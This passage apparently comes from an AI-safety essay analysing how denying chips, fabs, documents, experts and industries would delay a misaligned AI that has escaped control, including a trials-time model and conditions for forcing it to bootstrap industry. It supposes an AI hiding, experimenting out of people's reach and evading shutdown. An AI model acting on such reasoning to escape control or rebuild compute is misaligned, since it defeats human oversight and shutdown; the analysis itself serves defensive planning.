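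The argument about detection applies before denial, while the AI still has something to hide. Afterwards, it could experiment openly wherever people could not reach it. The argument about unwritten knowledge would still apply, but perhaps less strongly by then. Cotra expects more capable AI systems to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. She also expects companies to train AI systems on the work of fab technicians, because automating it would be profitable. If they do, they will have taught AI much of what denial is supposed to withhold.

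### Which delays better engineering would shorten

AI could probably shorten the delay caused by a shortage of experts more than any other delay. Germany and Japan had to send thousands of specialists to restart captured mines and oilfields. Once one copy of an AI has learned to run a machine, other copies can have the same skill almost immediately. They would still need workers on site, but those workers could have little training.

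Losing documents would delay a misaligned AI less than it delays people, because a more capable engineer should be able to reverse-engineer old parts faster than ASML's staff do. The loss would still matter because, as Gilli and colleagues argue about EUV scanners, taking a machine apart does not reveal everything its maker learned by trial and error.

Clever design can sometimes avoid the need for a missing part, as German engineers showed when they redesigned equipment to use simpler ball bearings. But it can't produce a mirror accurate enough for EUV lithography without suitable glass and polishing machines, which someone may have to build first.

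Physical processes are the hardest to hurry. A wafer can spend months in a fab, and a mirror for an EUV scanner takes months to make. If engineers need n trials in succession and each takes c months, the total is

T = n × c

Better engineering mainly reduces the number of trials needed. In a hypothetical case where each trial takes four months, 20 trials in a row would take six years and eight months. An AI that learned enough from each result to finish in five would need 20 months. It could also test several variations at once, if it had the equipment, or test a few steps of the process at a time rather than the whole process. Even if its first attempt worked, confirming that would take four months.

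Nobody has measured how much of a programme like China's is thinking and how much is waiting for physical work. If waiting took up half of a 20-year programme, even an AI with unlimited intelligence would need 10 years by the same route. It might find a quicker route, and it might also avoid some delays unrelated to engineering, such as Chinese chipmakers' reluctance to try domestic scanners while they could still buy ASML's.

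### When denial would force an AI to bootstrap

For denial to force an AI to rebuild industry from a small set of tools, people would have to achieve all of these:

- *Close the older fabs too.* A few percent of current AI chip production could be enough to replace the chips that fail.
- *Remove at least one essential industry everywhere.* The AI must have no substitute for it, and its stocks must run out before it can rebuild the industry. Otherwise a small surviving economy could simply grow.
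- *Keep it from getting enough workers.* A few hundred technicians or robots might maintain a large data centre, and a larger workforce could repair factories or take over new ones.
- *Stop it from reconnecting what is left.* People would have to guard the disabled plants, the isolated power sources and the stores of spare parts for as long as the AI could still use them.

Even then, the AI would still have scrap, a great deal of recorded knowledge and perhaps many working chips, so rebuilding could take it from a few years to many decades. People would have to use that time to find the computers it was still running on and shut them down.
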